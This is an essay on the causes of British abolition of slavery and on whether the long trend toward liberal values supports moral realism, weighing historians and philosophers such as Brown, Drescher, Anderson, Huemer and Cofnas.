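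The Act left slavery itself in place. Campaigners had expected it to decline once planters could no longer buy new captives. When it did not, they asked for milder treatment, then for gradual emancipation, and by the early 1830s for immediate emancipation. In 1833 about one in five British men over fifteen signed a petition. The Slavery Abolition Act of that year applied to roughly 800,000 people, though most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The government paid the slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 5 percent of Britain's annual output, and paid the slaves nothing.

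### Conscience and argument

For a long time, British historians credited the country's turn against slavery mostly to the consciences of a few good people. Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* quotes Lecky, the historian of the widening moral circle, who counted the crusade against slavery among the "three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations.

Some individuals do fit this account. In the 1740s John Woolman, a young Quaker in New Jersey, was working in a shop when his employer told him to write a bill of sale for a woman. He wrote it but said he thought slaveholding was inconsistent with Christianity, and he refused the next such request. He later spent years visiting Quaker slaveholders to persuade them to free their slaves.

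In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a 25-year-old Cambridge graduate, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize and knew almost nothing about the subject. He learned about the slave trade largely from a book by Anthony Benezet, a Quaker schoolteacher in Philadelphia. After winning, he was riding to London when he got off his horse and sat by the road, thinking that if what he had written was true, somebody ought to end it. He worked mainly on that cause until Parliament abolished the trade in 1807.

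Clarkson's case partly answers the puzzle in Yudkowsky's chronophone story of how anyone can reason their way to a conclusion they do not already hold. He had no settled conviction to defend when he began his research for a university essay competition. But the vice-chancellor who set the question already opposed the slave trade, so the competition was not a neutral inquiry.

Clarkson was moved mostly by information about how traders obtained captives and what happened to them at sea. He did not need a new religion or a new idea of liberty to be horrified. The committee's best-known image, a diagram of the slave ship Brookes with 454 people packed into the hold, also supplied facts rather than principles. Clarkson's conversion is therefore evidence for step 2, but we would equally expect it under hypothesis C, since his basic values need not have changed.

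The wider public may not have needed persuading that slavery was wrong. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown argues that people had long been able to see that it was wrong, but also saw it as the way the world worked. Roman lawyers had already called it contrary to nature. Brown thinks historians have underestimated the gap between holding a view and acting on it. He told 80,000 Hours that he himself cannot defend eating as much meat as he does, but eats it anyway.

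In Brown's account, the quarrel over British taxes in America helped to close this distance. In the 1760s and 1770s, colonists who objected to the taxes began to appeal to natural rights. British writers retorted that slaveholders had no business lecturing anyone about liberty, and Americans answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Hardly anyone on either side wanted to free the slaves, but both sides were now treating involvement in slavery as shameful, which made it creditable to oppose it. Benezet saw the opportunity and sent pamphlets all over the colonies and England asking about the natural rights of Africans.

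The idea of natural rights was centuries old when Britain turned against slavery, but for most of that time Europeans had not applied it to African slaves. Brown concludes that the idea could not have produced abolition by itself, though he gives new ideas more weight than he did in *Moral Capital*, his 2006 book on the origins of the movement. An old legal defence held that captives in a just war owed their lives to their captors, who could therefore enslave them. Brown notes that people began to treat this as a convenient fiction in the mid-eighteenth century. If he is right, politics gave people a reason to act against slavery after argument had removed an excuse for it.

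### Profit and the industrial towns

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams, a historian and later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, disputed the view that Britain abolished slavery out of virtue. He argued that the profits of slavery helped finance British industry, and that Britain gave slavery up when it was no longer worth protecting. By then the sugar colonies were in decline, and manufacturers resented the monopolies that kept colonial sugar expensive.

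Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that no such decline had occurred before 1807. He found that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it, and that British Caribbean colonies produced more than half the world's sugar in 1805. The title expresses his view that Britain acted against its economic interest. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the whole antislavery effort cost Britain about 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it no longer paid.

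This is strong evidence against the theory that slavery had become a burden to Britain. Interests may still have mattered, because a policy can cost a country a great deal while costing most of its supporters very little. Brown imagines a canvasser asking people in Nottingham whether they are for or against slavery. Few people there owned slaves, and it cost nothing to sign a petition against slavery.

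Figueroa and Fouka tested how much economic interests mattered. They collected about 12,000 petitions and compared them with the growth of industry in 9,134 English parishes. Because industry might have grown where reformers already lived, Figueroa and Fouka predicted its growth from coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills, both much older than the movement. Parishes that industrialised more sent more petitions. Manufacturers were also the largest group among the identifiable signers of Manchester's 1806 petition, and they tended to sign early.

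In the parliamentary votes of 1833, industrialist MPs favoured lower compensation for slaveholders and better terms for the freed. Only one of them had ties to the plantations, compared with 30 percent of MPs with merchant interests, 15 percent of MPs from the gentry and 7 percent of those with noble titles. Yet the nobles were, if anything, less favourable to abolition than the merchants, the reverse of what their investments would predict. Differences in moral concerns may explain the votes. Industrialists talked more about harm and fairness than other MPs did, whatever the subject of the debate, and nobles talked about them less, though this is a rough measure based on counting words from a list drawn up by modern psychologists. Figueroa and Fouka found no sign that support for free trade explained the votes.

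They conclude that industry gave money and influence to people who already leaned towards abolition and had little to lose from it. To the extent that this is right, it weakens step 2. A country can reverse its policy because power has passed to people with different values, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### What markets taught

In *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975), David Brion Davis proposed an explanation for why people in commerce and industry objected to slavery. He argued that British employers were building an economy on wage labour, often under harsh discipline, and that condemning slavery made wage labour look free by comparison. Davis thought the abolitionists' concern was sincere but selective in a way that suited their class, since they found it easier to see cruelty on a Jamaican plantation than in a Lancashire mill.

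Thomas Haskell, in two articles published in 1985, objected that an interest people do not know they are serving explains little. He proposed that markets had changed how people thought. A merchant who lives by contracts has to keep promises and foresee the distant effects of what he does today. Haskell asked his readers to consider a stranger starving in another country. They could fly there and save a life, but they don't feel like murderers for staying at home. In his view, people feel responsible for distant suffering only if four things are true of them:

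1. They believe that they ought to help strangers.
2. They see themselves as causally involved in the suffering.
3. They know of a way to stop it.
4. The remedy is familiar enough that failing to use it feels like a choice.

Christianity had taught the first of these conditions for centuries, and Haskell thought that commerce supplied the other three. The sugar boycott fits his theory well. In 1791 the pamphleteer William Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving it up for 21 months. He was telling people that they were involved and that they could help by changing what they put in their tea.

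Davis answered Haskell that if commerce caused abolitionism, the Dutch should have led the way. They were the most commercial people in seventeenth-century Europe, but they produced hardly any antislavery movement and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Haskell's theory can still be right if commerce was necessary for abolitionism but not sufficient. It would then help to explain why no movement arose in ancient Rome, but not why one arose in Britain before Holland.

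The dispute matters for step 2 because reflection plays a different role in each theory. Fox's readers learned something true about their own part in the slave trade, which counts as reflection. If Davis is right, people's interests influenced which facts they noticed, and they might have reached a different conclusion if it had suited them.

### Slave resistance and Anderson's experiments

Slaves resisted slavery without needing arguments like Fox's. Somerset's case began with his escape, and in 1791 the slaves of Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, began the revolution that created Haiti. Just after Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of slaves in western Jamaica rose under Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon, and killed about fourteen white people. In response, soldiers, militia and courts killed more than 500 slaves, and white mobs burned down chapels. Missionaries came back to Britain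 and told large audiences what they had seen. Parliament passed the emancipation Act less than two years after the revolt began.

Slaves had rebelled for centuries without prompting Britain to free them, and Jamaica itself had a major rising in 1760. When Jamaica's slaves rebelled in 1831, Britain already had a mass campaign to take up their cause. The Reform Act of 1832, which widened the vote for other reasons, then removed many of the planters' allies from Parliament. The 1831 revolt probably hastened emancipation, but it could hardly have done so in 1760.

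The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives resistance a larger role. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes moral inquiry as a search for rules that everyone affected can accept. Powerful people are poor judges of this because they easily mistake what suits them for what is right. She thinks argument alone seldom corrects them, and that the people subject to their rules have to refuse to comply.

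Anderson uses the debate over American slavery to show how little abstract principles could settle. Francis Wayland, a Baptist minister and university president, argued that slavery could not survive for an instant if people followed the Golden Rule and treated others as they would want to be treated. Albert Bledsoe quoted this in *Liberty and Slavery*, a proslavery book of 1856, and objected that it was a strong assertion rather than an argument. Defenders of slavery also accepted the rule, but they took it to mean that a master should treat his slaves as he could reasonably wish to be treated if he were a slave, which meant kindly. The Golden Rule can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over what a slave may reasonably ask for.

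Even a sincere opponent of slavery could reason badly about it from a distance. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once but wanted most slaves to wait decades for freedom, because he feared immediate emancipation would bring chaos. Anderson sees a racial bias in this difference. Slaves could show distant opponents what they had failed to imagine. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than free workers in the North, but Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers came south asking to be slaves.

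Anderson takes from the philosopher John Dewey the idea that people should also test moral principles by living under them, which she calls experiments in living. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she treats the societies that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments of this kind. Their results were open to dispute. When former slaves would not work long hours on the sugar estates, many white observers blamed laziness. The freed people were growing food for themselves and spending time with their families. They wanted to be their own masters, an ambition that white people admired in each other. Brown thinks the planters who had predicted that free labour would fail on the estates were largely right. This is compatible with Anderson's account, because the planters were judging free labour by how much sugar the estates would produce, and the freed people had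 other aims. The difference supports Anderson's view that the people affected should help decide what counts as success.

The experiments cannot explain why Britain abolished slavery, since most of them came afterwards. At most, they could have influenced later decisions, such as those in the United States. Anderson's account of resistance also fits Britain less well than America. Tam points out in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that most of the campaigners were white Britons. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, two former slaves, wrote influential books and formed a group called the Sons of Africa, but they were in a small minority. Cugoano also demanded an end to slavery when the committee was asking only for an end to the trade.

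Tam also denies that the public had a moral error to correct. Defenders of the trade in Parliament rarely claimed that Africans deserved slavery, and talked about commerce instead. She infers that people already knew slavery was wrong, but kept quiet because Britons expected each other to put national prosperity first. On her account, the campaign succeeded by making the slave trade a stain on British honour. This would explain how hundreds of thousands of people signed within five years, which would be very fast for a change in moral belief. But her evidence about private belief is indirect, because politicians sometimes avoid an argument that sounds bad even if they and many of their listeners accept it.

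Anderson and Tam also disagree about John Newton, who captained slave ships, became a clergyman and wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which describes a lecture by Anderson, Newton came to look back on his trade with horror only when abolitionists began to challenge it. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind earlier and only found the courage to say so in 1788. Although Newton wrote a good deal about himself, it is still hard to tell when or why his views changed.

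The early abolitionists are evidence against any strong version of Anderson's claim. Woolman acted on his conscience when there was no movement to join, and Clarkson's own essay persuaded him. Neither man had much to lose by his conclusion, which suggests the narrower claim that argument seldom persuades people who profit from a practice. Moral change also doesn't always require victims to take part. In 1822 Parliament banned the cruel treatment of cattle and horses, which cannot organise. William Wilberforce, who had led the fight against the slave trade in Parliament, helped found a society to enforce the law. Campaigners for farmed animals now study the antislavery movement for tactics, for example in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017).

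Anderson credits the British abolitionists with inventing the social movement, including its local branches, slogans, petitions and report cards on legislators. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), she accepts that people can use the same methods for bad causes, so a movement's success does not prove that its members reasoned well. She suggests asking whether the movement counteracted the biases of the powerful. Blunden and Lane object that such tests of method are less neutral than they look. A slaveholder, for example, could also complain that nobody had listened to him, and deciding how much his complaint should count already requires a moral judgement.

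### Aristotle and moral enhancement

Pleasants (2018) argues in *Would Aristotle Have Seen the Wrongness of Slavery* that biomedical moral enhancement would not have helped Aristotle to see that slavery is wrong. Some philosophers have proposed this kind of enhancement, which would use drugs or other treatments to make people more sympathetic or fairer. If bias and indifference kept slavery going, such people might have ended it sooner.

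Pleasants quotes Haskell's remark that before the eighteenth century practically nobody, however compassionate, thought slavery an intolerable evil. If so, a shortage of compassion can't explain why people accepted it. Pleasants thinks people in the past had about the same moral capacities as people today. On this view, people who now condemn racism and sexism have no better moral psychology than their openly prejudiced ancestors, but live in a society that has changed its practices and taught them to see the old ones as wrong. Likewise, Aristotle failed to condemn slavery because it still looked natural or necessary in his society.

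The ancient evidence supports Pleasants's view. Aristotle had heard the objection that slavery was unjust, and Seneca sympathised with slaves but did not conclude that anyone should free them. The Quakers provide an even better test, because some settled in Pennsylvania and others in Barbados. They shared a faith that opposed violence and luxury and let anyone speak at meetings. In Pennsylvania and its neighbours, slaves never made up more than a fifth of the population, and poor white people did the same kinds of work. Barbados depended on sugar and slaves. Some Quakers in both places objected to slavery, but according to Brown, as reported by 80,000 Hours, those in Barbados were soon silenced and never produced an important abolitionist movement.

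But social conditions do not explain who objected first. Benjamin Lay had seen slavery while living in Barbados, before he moved to Pennsylvania. At a Quaker meeting in 1738, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice, splashing the slaveholders near him with imitation blood. His fellow Quakers disowned him. They lived under the same laws and in the same economy, so the difference must have been in Lay himself. In 1758, a few months before he died, he heard that the Philadelphia Quakers had decided to discipline members who traded in slaves.

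A treatment that produced more people like Lay might therefore have produced more dissenters. A morally enhanced Aristotle might have agreed with Alcidamas that nature made nobody a slave, but some people in Athens already said this, and slavery continued there. Pleasants is probably right that moral enhancement would not have ended ancient slavery, but he has less reason to be confident about how it would have affected Aristotle's opinion.

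### Could Britain have kept slavery?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that abolition could easily not have happened. He relies heavily on Brown, but Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses the unusual circumstances after Britain lost its American colonies, while MacAskill stresses the choices that activists made.

Brown thinks the unlikely part was that an antislavery movement appeared at all. Once one existed, it could keep trying until the politics turned in its favour, and it kept trying for about fifty years. He doubts that industry would have made slavery obsolete. Roman slaves worked as officials, and rulers elsewhere made captive boys into soldiers, so slaveholders could probably have found uses for slaves in a modern economy too. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

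The main evidence for contingency is that nothing similar happened anywhere else. 80,000 Hours puts the argument this way in its notes on the interview: if abolition had been inevitable, several independent movements should have arisen over the course of history, so that another could have succeeded if one failed. Suppose that twenty large slaveholding societies each had a probability p of producing a lasting movement independently. The probability that exactly one of them would do so is

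20 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹.

Suppose twenty slaveholding societies each lasted a long time, and each independently had a probability p of producing abolitionists. The chance that exactly one would do so is about 1 in 52,000 if p is one half, and about 38 percent if p is 5 percent. The number twenty is invented, but the record clearly counts against the idea that any slaveholding society will probably produce abolitionists if it lasts long enough.

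The calculation assumes that p was the same everywhere, but it may have been much higher in a country with newspapers, factories and an elected parliament than in Rome. Britain was among the first such countries, and it then used its navy and diplomats to press others to act against slavery too. Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force. If that is true, we can't know what Brazil or Spain would have done without British pressure, and the absence of other movements is weak evidence about modern societies. Brown's claim is slightly too strong, though. Vermont and Pennsylvania passed laws against slavery in 1777 and 1780, before the London committee existed, although the same Quaker and revolutionary ideas influenced them. France abolished slavery in 1794, after the slaves of Saint-Domingue had taken their freedom by force, but Napoleon restored it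 in 1802.

Earlier bans on slave trading and declines in slavery are weak evidence that abolition arose more than once. In AD 9 the Chinese ruler Wang Mang prohibited the sale of slaves. In his edict he complained that markets kept them in pens with cattle and horses, violating the principle that human beings are the noblest of creatures. He withdrew the ban three years later. In 1587 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was unifying Japan, protested that Portuguese merchants were shipping Japanese people abroad as slaves, and he soon banned the trade in people. But in the 1590s his armies brought back thousands of captives from Korea. In England about a tenth of the people recorded in Domesday Book in 1086 were slaves. Within two centuries there were practically none, mainly because lords found serfs more useful.

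Brown's reply to such cases is that before the eighteenth century people opposed the enslavement of particular groups, or particular abuses, and did not set out to end slavery everywhere. The Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the enslavement of Native Americans, and Muslim reformers in West Africa tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christians. This explanation fits the Japanese case, since Hideyoshi was protecting his own subjects. It fits Wang Mang less well, because his edict appealed to the worth of human beings in general, but he had no movement behind him to revive the ban after he gave it up. In England slavery faded without abolitionists, but that did not prevent the English from taking it up again later in America.

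The moral objection to slavery arose independently in Greece, in Gregory's Asia Minor and in China, but a lasting movement against it arose only once. This suggests that reflection tends to lead people to doubt slavery, but that their doubts probably would not have ended it without a good deal of luck. Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition had been very unlikely, but in his other interview he said only that it was not inevitable. He added that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had a movement, though a different one.

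### Slaveholders who gave up their slaves

Reflection was probably necessary for Britain to turn against slavery, since the committee of 1787 would not have existed without people who had thought about slavery and decided that it had to stop. But reflection was clearly not sufficient, because the Germantown protest of 1688 contained much of the moral case and achieved nothing. A single country's history is not enough to establish how often reflection changes a society's morals.

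The best evidence for hypothesis R would be slaveholders who gave up their slaves because of argument alone, but there were few of them in the British case. Caribbean planters resisted abolition to the end and took the compensation. Most people who signed petitions against slavery owned no slaves, and many of them probably disliked slavery already.

The Philadelphia Quakers come closest to a case of moral change through reflection. They knew what slavery was, many of them lost money by ending it, and Woolman and others had argued with them for years. They also had other motives. Brown describes a group that feared it had become too much like its neighbours and gave up slavery partly to recover a distinct identity. After 1776, members who kept their slaves faced expulsion. But Woolman and his allies argued from consistency. They told Quakers that slavery required violence, which Quakers rejected,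 and that it fed wealth and pride, which they distrusted. The slaveholders who agreed were removing an inconsistency from their values, which is reflection in the strict sense. Their grandparents had shared those values but refused to condemn slavery.

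## The long trend toward liberal values and its rival explanations

Britain's turn against slavery is a single case, and luck may have played a large part in it. But many other societies have changed their moral views over the last few centuries, often on several issues and in much the same direction. If reflection caused those changes, step 2 of the argument has much broader support than abolition alone provides. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks moral insight caused them, and he treats the trend as evidence that people have been discovering moral truths.

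### The trend Huemer describes

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses "liberal" broadly, to describe anyone who regards people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He finds movement toward these values on nine issues: war, murder, slavery, torture, execution, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation and colonisation. By the estimates he uses, other people caused between 10 and 30 percent of deaths in small societies without a state. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Medieval courts could execute people for gossip or for stealing cabbages. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by 2010.

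Huemer argues that opinions changed along with practices. Peter the Great earned his title by attacking his neighbours, but people today would be more likely to call such a ruler a criminal. An American politician who proposed the segregation laws of the 1950s today would end his career. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal.

Murder rates are poor evidence about values, though. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, points out that the American rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, yet nobody thinks Americans disapprove of murder more now. Some of the other trends have recently stalled or reversed. Recorded executions reached their highest level in decades in 2025. In 2024, for the first time in over twenty years, the V-Dem Institute counted more autocracies (91) than democracies (88).

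The trend may also be a partial return to something older. Huemer says it has been going on for millennia, but Cofnas notes that every nomadic foraging society anthropologists have observed refuses to let one man give orders to another and requires hunters to share their meat. If early humans lived the same way, equality among men was normal until farming produced kings and slaves, and has partly recovered since. But foragers were far from liberal towards outsiders. In the groups Cofnas cites, war caused between 8 and 59 percent of male deaths.

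### What the World Values Survey finds

Huemer relies mainly on laws, events and death rates, which are indirect evidence of what people think. The World Values Survey asks people directly, and has covered more than 450,000 of them in 120 countries since 1981, according to the Policy Institute at King's report *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. Researchers often reduce the answers to two scales, described in *Cultural values and digital gap*. One runs from traditional values, centred on religion, family and homeland, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of people who live differently.

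The latest complete wave of the World Values Survey is the seventh, which ran from 2017 to 2022. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories. The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* reports that the organisers closed the wave in April 2024 with an update that added India. An eighth wave began in January 2024, and *WVS World Values Survey*, from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, gives 2026 as its planned end.

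Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compared answers to these surveys from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022, and found that the cultures' values had moved further apart. The cultures diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, and the gap grew especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Robin Hanson's blog post *World Value Drift* lists the questions with the most divergence, starting with whether homosexuality and euthanasia are justifiable and how important it is for children to obey. A plot in *Worldwide divergence of values* shows countries in Europe, Oceania and the Americas moving toward the liberal answers while opinion elsewhere stayed about the same.

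Societies can diverge in this way even as the world as a whole becomes more liberal. Suppose 40 percent of people in one group of countries and 30 percent in another accept homosexuality. If the first figure rises to 70 and the second stays where it is, the gap grows from 10 points to 40, but the average of the two rises from 35 to 50. Huemer could say that the second group will catch up, since he expects convergence to take centuries. The survey also covers only four decades. And the questions with the most divergence concern sex, family and death, whereas open defenders of slavery are now rare everywhere. Still, his argument depends on societies converging, and on these questions they have been diverging.

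Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries with similar income per person held similar values throughout the period, and that being neighbours became a stronger predictor of similar values over time. One would expect neither pattern if each country were working out the truth for itself.

### From convergence to moral truth

Huemer defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, and that people can know some of these truths. His argument is an inference to the best explanation:

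1. Over the centuries, societies around the world have moved toward liberal values on many issues.
2. Biological evolution can't explain this.
3. Culture alone can't explain it without a large coincidence.
4. If liberalism is roughly true, and people can partly grasp moral truths, we should expect such a trend.
5. So the trend is evidence for moral realism, and for liberalism in particular.

For premise 2, Huemer considers three possibilities. If liberal values help people leave more descendants, they should have spread during the couple of hundred thousand years before recorded history. If they don't, evolution may explain why people were once illiberal, but not why they became liberal. And if liberal values have only recently become an advantage, the change was far too quick for evolution to explain, since racists in the 1960s did not start having fewer children than everyone else. Huemer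 also considers a gene that makes people liberal once they are rich and safe. He answers that the aristocrats of the past were rich and safe and still oppressed everyone else.

Culture can change fast enough, but Huemer thinks that appealing to it only raises the question of why so many cultures changed in the same direction. One could explain each change separately. Perhaps industry made slavery unprofitable, some other development helped women to get the vote, and a third made war seem less glorious. He finds it hard to believe that so many unrelated causes happened to produce results that all fit one moral outlook. If each of his nine issues could equally well have gone either way, and independently of the others, the chance of all nine going the liberal way would be

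(1/2)⁹ = 1/512.

Premise 4 depends on an account of how moral insight spreads. People differ in how biased they are, and in any society a few will notice some of its moral errors, though they will rarely see far beyond their neighbours. In 1689, for example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because he thought their oaths were worthless. Huemer expects such reformers to argue better than their opponents, because it takes some rationality to see through an accepted error. He also expects them to have more influence, since many are writers, professors or leaders. Once they succeed, the next generation can see a little further. After Europeans had accepted Locke's kind of toleration, they could consider tolerating atheists too.

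If this account is right, it supports steps 2 and 3 of the argument from moral history. Reflection would have caused much of the change, and many small steps would have led to values that the people who started the process would have found outrageous.

### Self-interest and empathy

Cofnas accepts that values have converged but rejects premise 3. Most people dislike being bullied, robbed or sent to die for the benefit of their rulers, and when they get the power to stop it, they tend to demand equality and protection for themselves. They need no knowledge of moral truths to do this, and the same motive would push every society in the same direction, so the convergence would not be a coincidence. Change was slow in large states because kings had armies, whereas a dozen foragers could easily gang up on a bully.

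Self-interest explains why people want liberal treatment for themselves, but not why they grant it to others. Cofnas adds three causes. First, people tend to feel empathy for those they live with. Second, one group's success encourages the next to make demands. In 1780, for example, a slave named Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard the new Massachusetts constitution read aloud, including its declaration that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Third, states that suppress violence give people less need to be aggressive, and people who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it. One warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people with very high rates of death in war, needed someone to enforce a truce more than he needed moral insight. He told an anthropologist that his side was tired of fighting but could not trust its enemies.

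Cofnas asks why the American revolutionaries, if they had grasped a truth about equality, failed to see that it applied to their slaves. One answer, from Huemer's account, is that reformers see only slightly further than their neighbours, as Locke did. But this does not explain why reformers so often failed to apply their insight when it conflicted with their own interests. Attitudes to foreigners, who have no votes with which to demand more aid, suggest a similar limit. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters that Cofnas cites, 57 percent thought the government spent too much on foreign aid and 6 percent thought it spent too little.

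Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, though. Most British people who signed petitions against slavery had nothing to gain, and animals could not campaign for the laws that protect them from cruelty. Here Cofnas has to rely on empathy. He argues that empathy does not track moral truth either, because it evolved to help our ancestors care for relatives and exchange favours. A realist could reply that eyes also evolved because they were useful, and we still learn about the world through them. But eyes were useful because they were accurate, and it is harder to show that empathy helped our ancestors by being accurate about right and wrong.

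Even if Cofnas is right about moral truth, reflection could still have played a large part. People often learn through empathy that somebody else is suffering, and learning such facts is part of reflection. The diagram of the slave ship Brookes moved people in this way.

### A moral realism based on self-interest

In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) accepts Cofnas's history but denies that it undermines every kind of moral realism. It does undermine Huemer's kind, in which moral truths are independent of what anyone wants. But some philosophers, beginning with Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, have held that moral truths are about what people should do to achieve their own ends. If they are right, people who sensibly pursue their long-term interests are tracking moral truth, and Cofnas's history describes how they do it.

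Arvan mentions several arguments that self-interest leads to liberal values. David Gauthier held that rational people need rules for cooperation, and that others will freely accept only rules that treat them fairly. Peter Vanderschraaf modelled people learning from repeated bargaining and found that their conventions cluster around equal division. Arvan himself argues that because nobody knows what their future selves will need, and people who murder, steal or lie often ruin their own lives, a prudent person will avoid these risks and end up treating others fairly. He also thinks oppression is bad for oppressors in the long run because it leads to revolt. He thinks one advantage of these theories is that historians could check their predictions about how convergence should happen.

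Some people benefit from oppression all their lives, which is a problem for the theory. Arvan admits that kings and slaveholders may have done so, and that this raises the question of whether moral requirements apply to everyone in all circumstances. Most Roman slaveholders died without facing a revolt. If moral truths are about their own interests, it is hard to see what they got wrong. The theory therefore explains why slavery might be unstable over many generations better than it explains why a particular Roman should have freed his slaves.

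### Shared causes and consistency

Cofnas also discusses an explanation by the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, who thinks the data fit antirealism better than realism. Antirealism here is the view that there are no moral truths independent of human attitudes, or none that anyone can know. Hopster expects societies that trade and exchange information to end up with roughly the same moral outlook, because people tend to conform.

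On this view, Huemer's nine issues were never independent. Opposition to slavery encouraged opposition to racism, campaigners for women's rights borrowed arguments and tactics from campaigners for racial equality, and the end of empires created new democracies. If a single cause moved all nine issues together and was equally likely to push either way, the chance of all nine going the liberal way would be 1/2 instead of 1/512. Societies also had common experiences. The horror of the Second World War led directly to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, which governments negotiated together at the United Nations. And societies with similar economies face similar problems of cooperation, which similar rules may solve best.

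Hopster's explanation also includes argument. People want their views to be consistent. If they condemn dogfighting, a friend can ask why they accept factory farming, and they must either find a relevant difference or change their minds. We can explain why such arguments work without assuming an independent moral truth. But the wish for consistency does not determine which view a person will give up. For example, someone who notices that they treat foreigners worse than neighbours could become consistent by treating their neighbours worse.

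Huemer objects that economic explanations account for only one issue at a time. This is a good reply to the claim that industry made slavery unprofitable, but it is much weaker against causes that affect many issues together, such as prosperity, education or a world war. Antirealists also explain the timing better. People had known arguments against slavery for two thousand years before abolition, and Pleasants argues that abolitionism could succeed only once wage labour offered a workable alternative.

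If this is right, reflection could have mattered a great deal even if there were no moral truths for it to discover. Step 2 therefore does not depend on whether moral realism is true.

### Values spread by pressure

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of them were independent, since some might have copied their customs from others. The same question applies to moral convergence. If every pair of societies has the same correlation ρ, then n societies tell us as much about the average tendency as

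n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Huemer plots when 49 countries abolished slavery. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about eight independent cases, and with a correlation of 0.5, about two. Nobody knows the true figure, but it is unlikely to be small, because Britain pressed so many other countries to abolish slavery.

Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, describes several ways in which people can come to agree without good reasons. Islamic states from the seventh century onwards protected non-Muslims but required them to pay a special tax. Conversion saved money, and later generations grew up believing what their ancestors had professed for convenience. In tenth-century Denmark, adopting Christianity helped the kingdom stay independent of the Germans, and the wealth of Christian countries impressed the nobility. One of Charlemagne's laws prescribed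 death for Saxons who refused baptism. It would therefore be a mistake to count the Danes, Saxons and Franks as three peoples who each recognised the truth of Christianity.

Pressure has spread both liberal and illiberal values. Japanese women gained the vote in 1945, during the American occupation. In 1860 Britain gave India a penal code that punished sex between men, and colonial officials copied the provision in much of Asia and Africa. Some countries that still have such laws defend them as part of their own tradition.

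None of this proves that people hold their views for bad reasons. People can adopt a value under pressure and later endorse it after much thought, as many Japanese people surely have. Hassan concludes that convergence alone is no evidence for realism, and that realists would have to show from the history that argument caused the convergence. The same standard applies to anyone who uses the trend to support step 2.

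### Could the trend have gone the other way?

Cofnas and Hopster disagree about how much luck was involved in the spread of liberal values. Hopster thinks the culture now spreading around the world is fairly liberal partly by accident. If he is right, a different outcome of the Second World War might have led to convergence on very different values. Cofnas replies that the pressure toward liberalism comes from within every society, because ordinary people everywhere dislike oppression. Huemer, like Cofnas, thinks the trend is too orderly to be an accident. But Cofnas's position shows that a trend can be hard to avoid without tracking truth.

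A related objection is that even if there has been moral progress, Huemer cannot explain it. Fashion, prejudice and loyalty to one's group influence what people think is right, and all of these could easily have been different. If these influences have no connection with moral truth, anyone whose moral views are correct has been lucky. If they do have a connection, Huemer has to explain it, which is harder because he accepts that moral facts may not cause anything.

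He replies that mathematical facts don't cause anything either, yet people know many of them. He adds that one fact can help explain another without causing it. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, if slavery is unjust, and if people tend to abolish what they consider unjust, then abolition was likely sooner or later.

This shows that his explanation is coherent but still vague. It does not predict that abolition would come in the nineteenth century instead of the fourth, when Gregory of Nyssa condemned slave ownership. By comparison, the hypothesis that trade makes countries more peaceful predicts where and when peace should occur. Moral reformers also have nothing like the proofs that let mathematicians check whether a supposed insight is correct, and people who were confident and wrong may have felt just as sure as Locke did.

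### Judging the past by present standards

People judge past values by their present ones, which the trend itself gave them, so any long trend would look like progress to those living at the end of it. A French monk in 1300 could have looked back over a thousand years in which gladiators had disappeared, emperors had made it a crime to kill unwanted infants, and one people after another had given up its gods. He might have reasoned about Christianity as Huemer does about liberalism, and concluded that it had triumphed because it was true.

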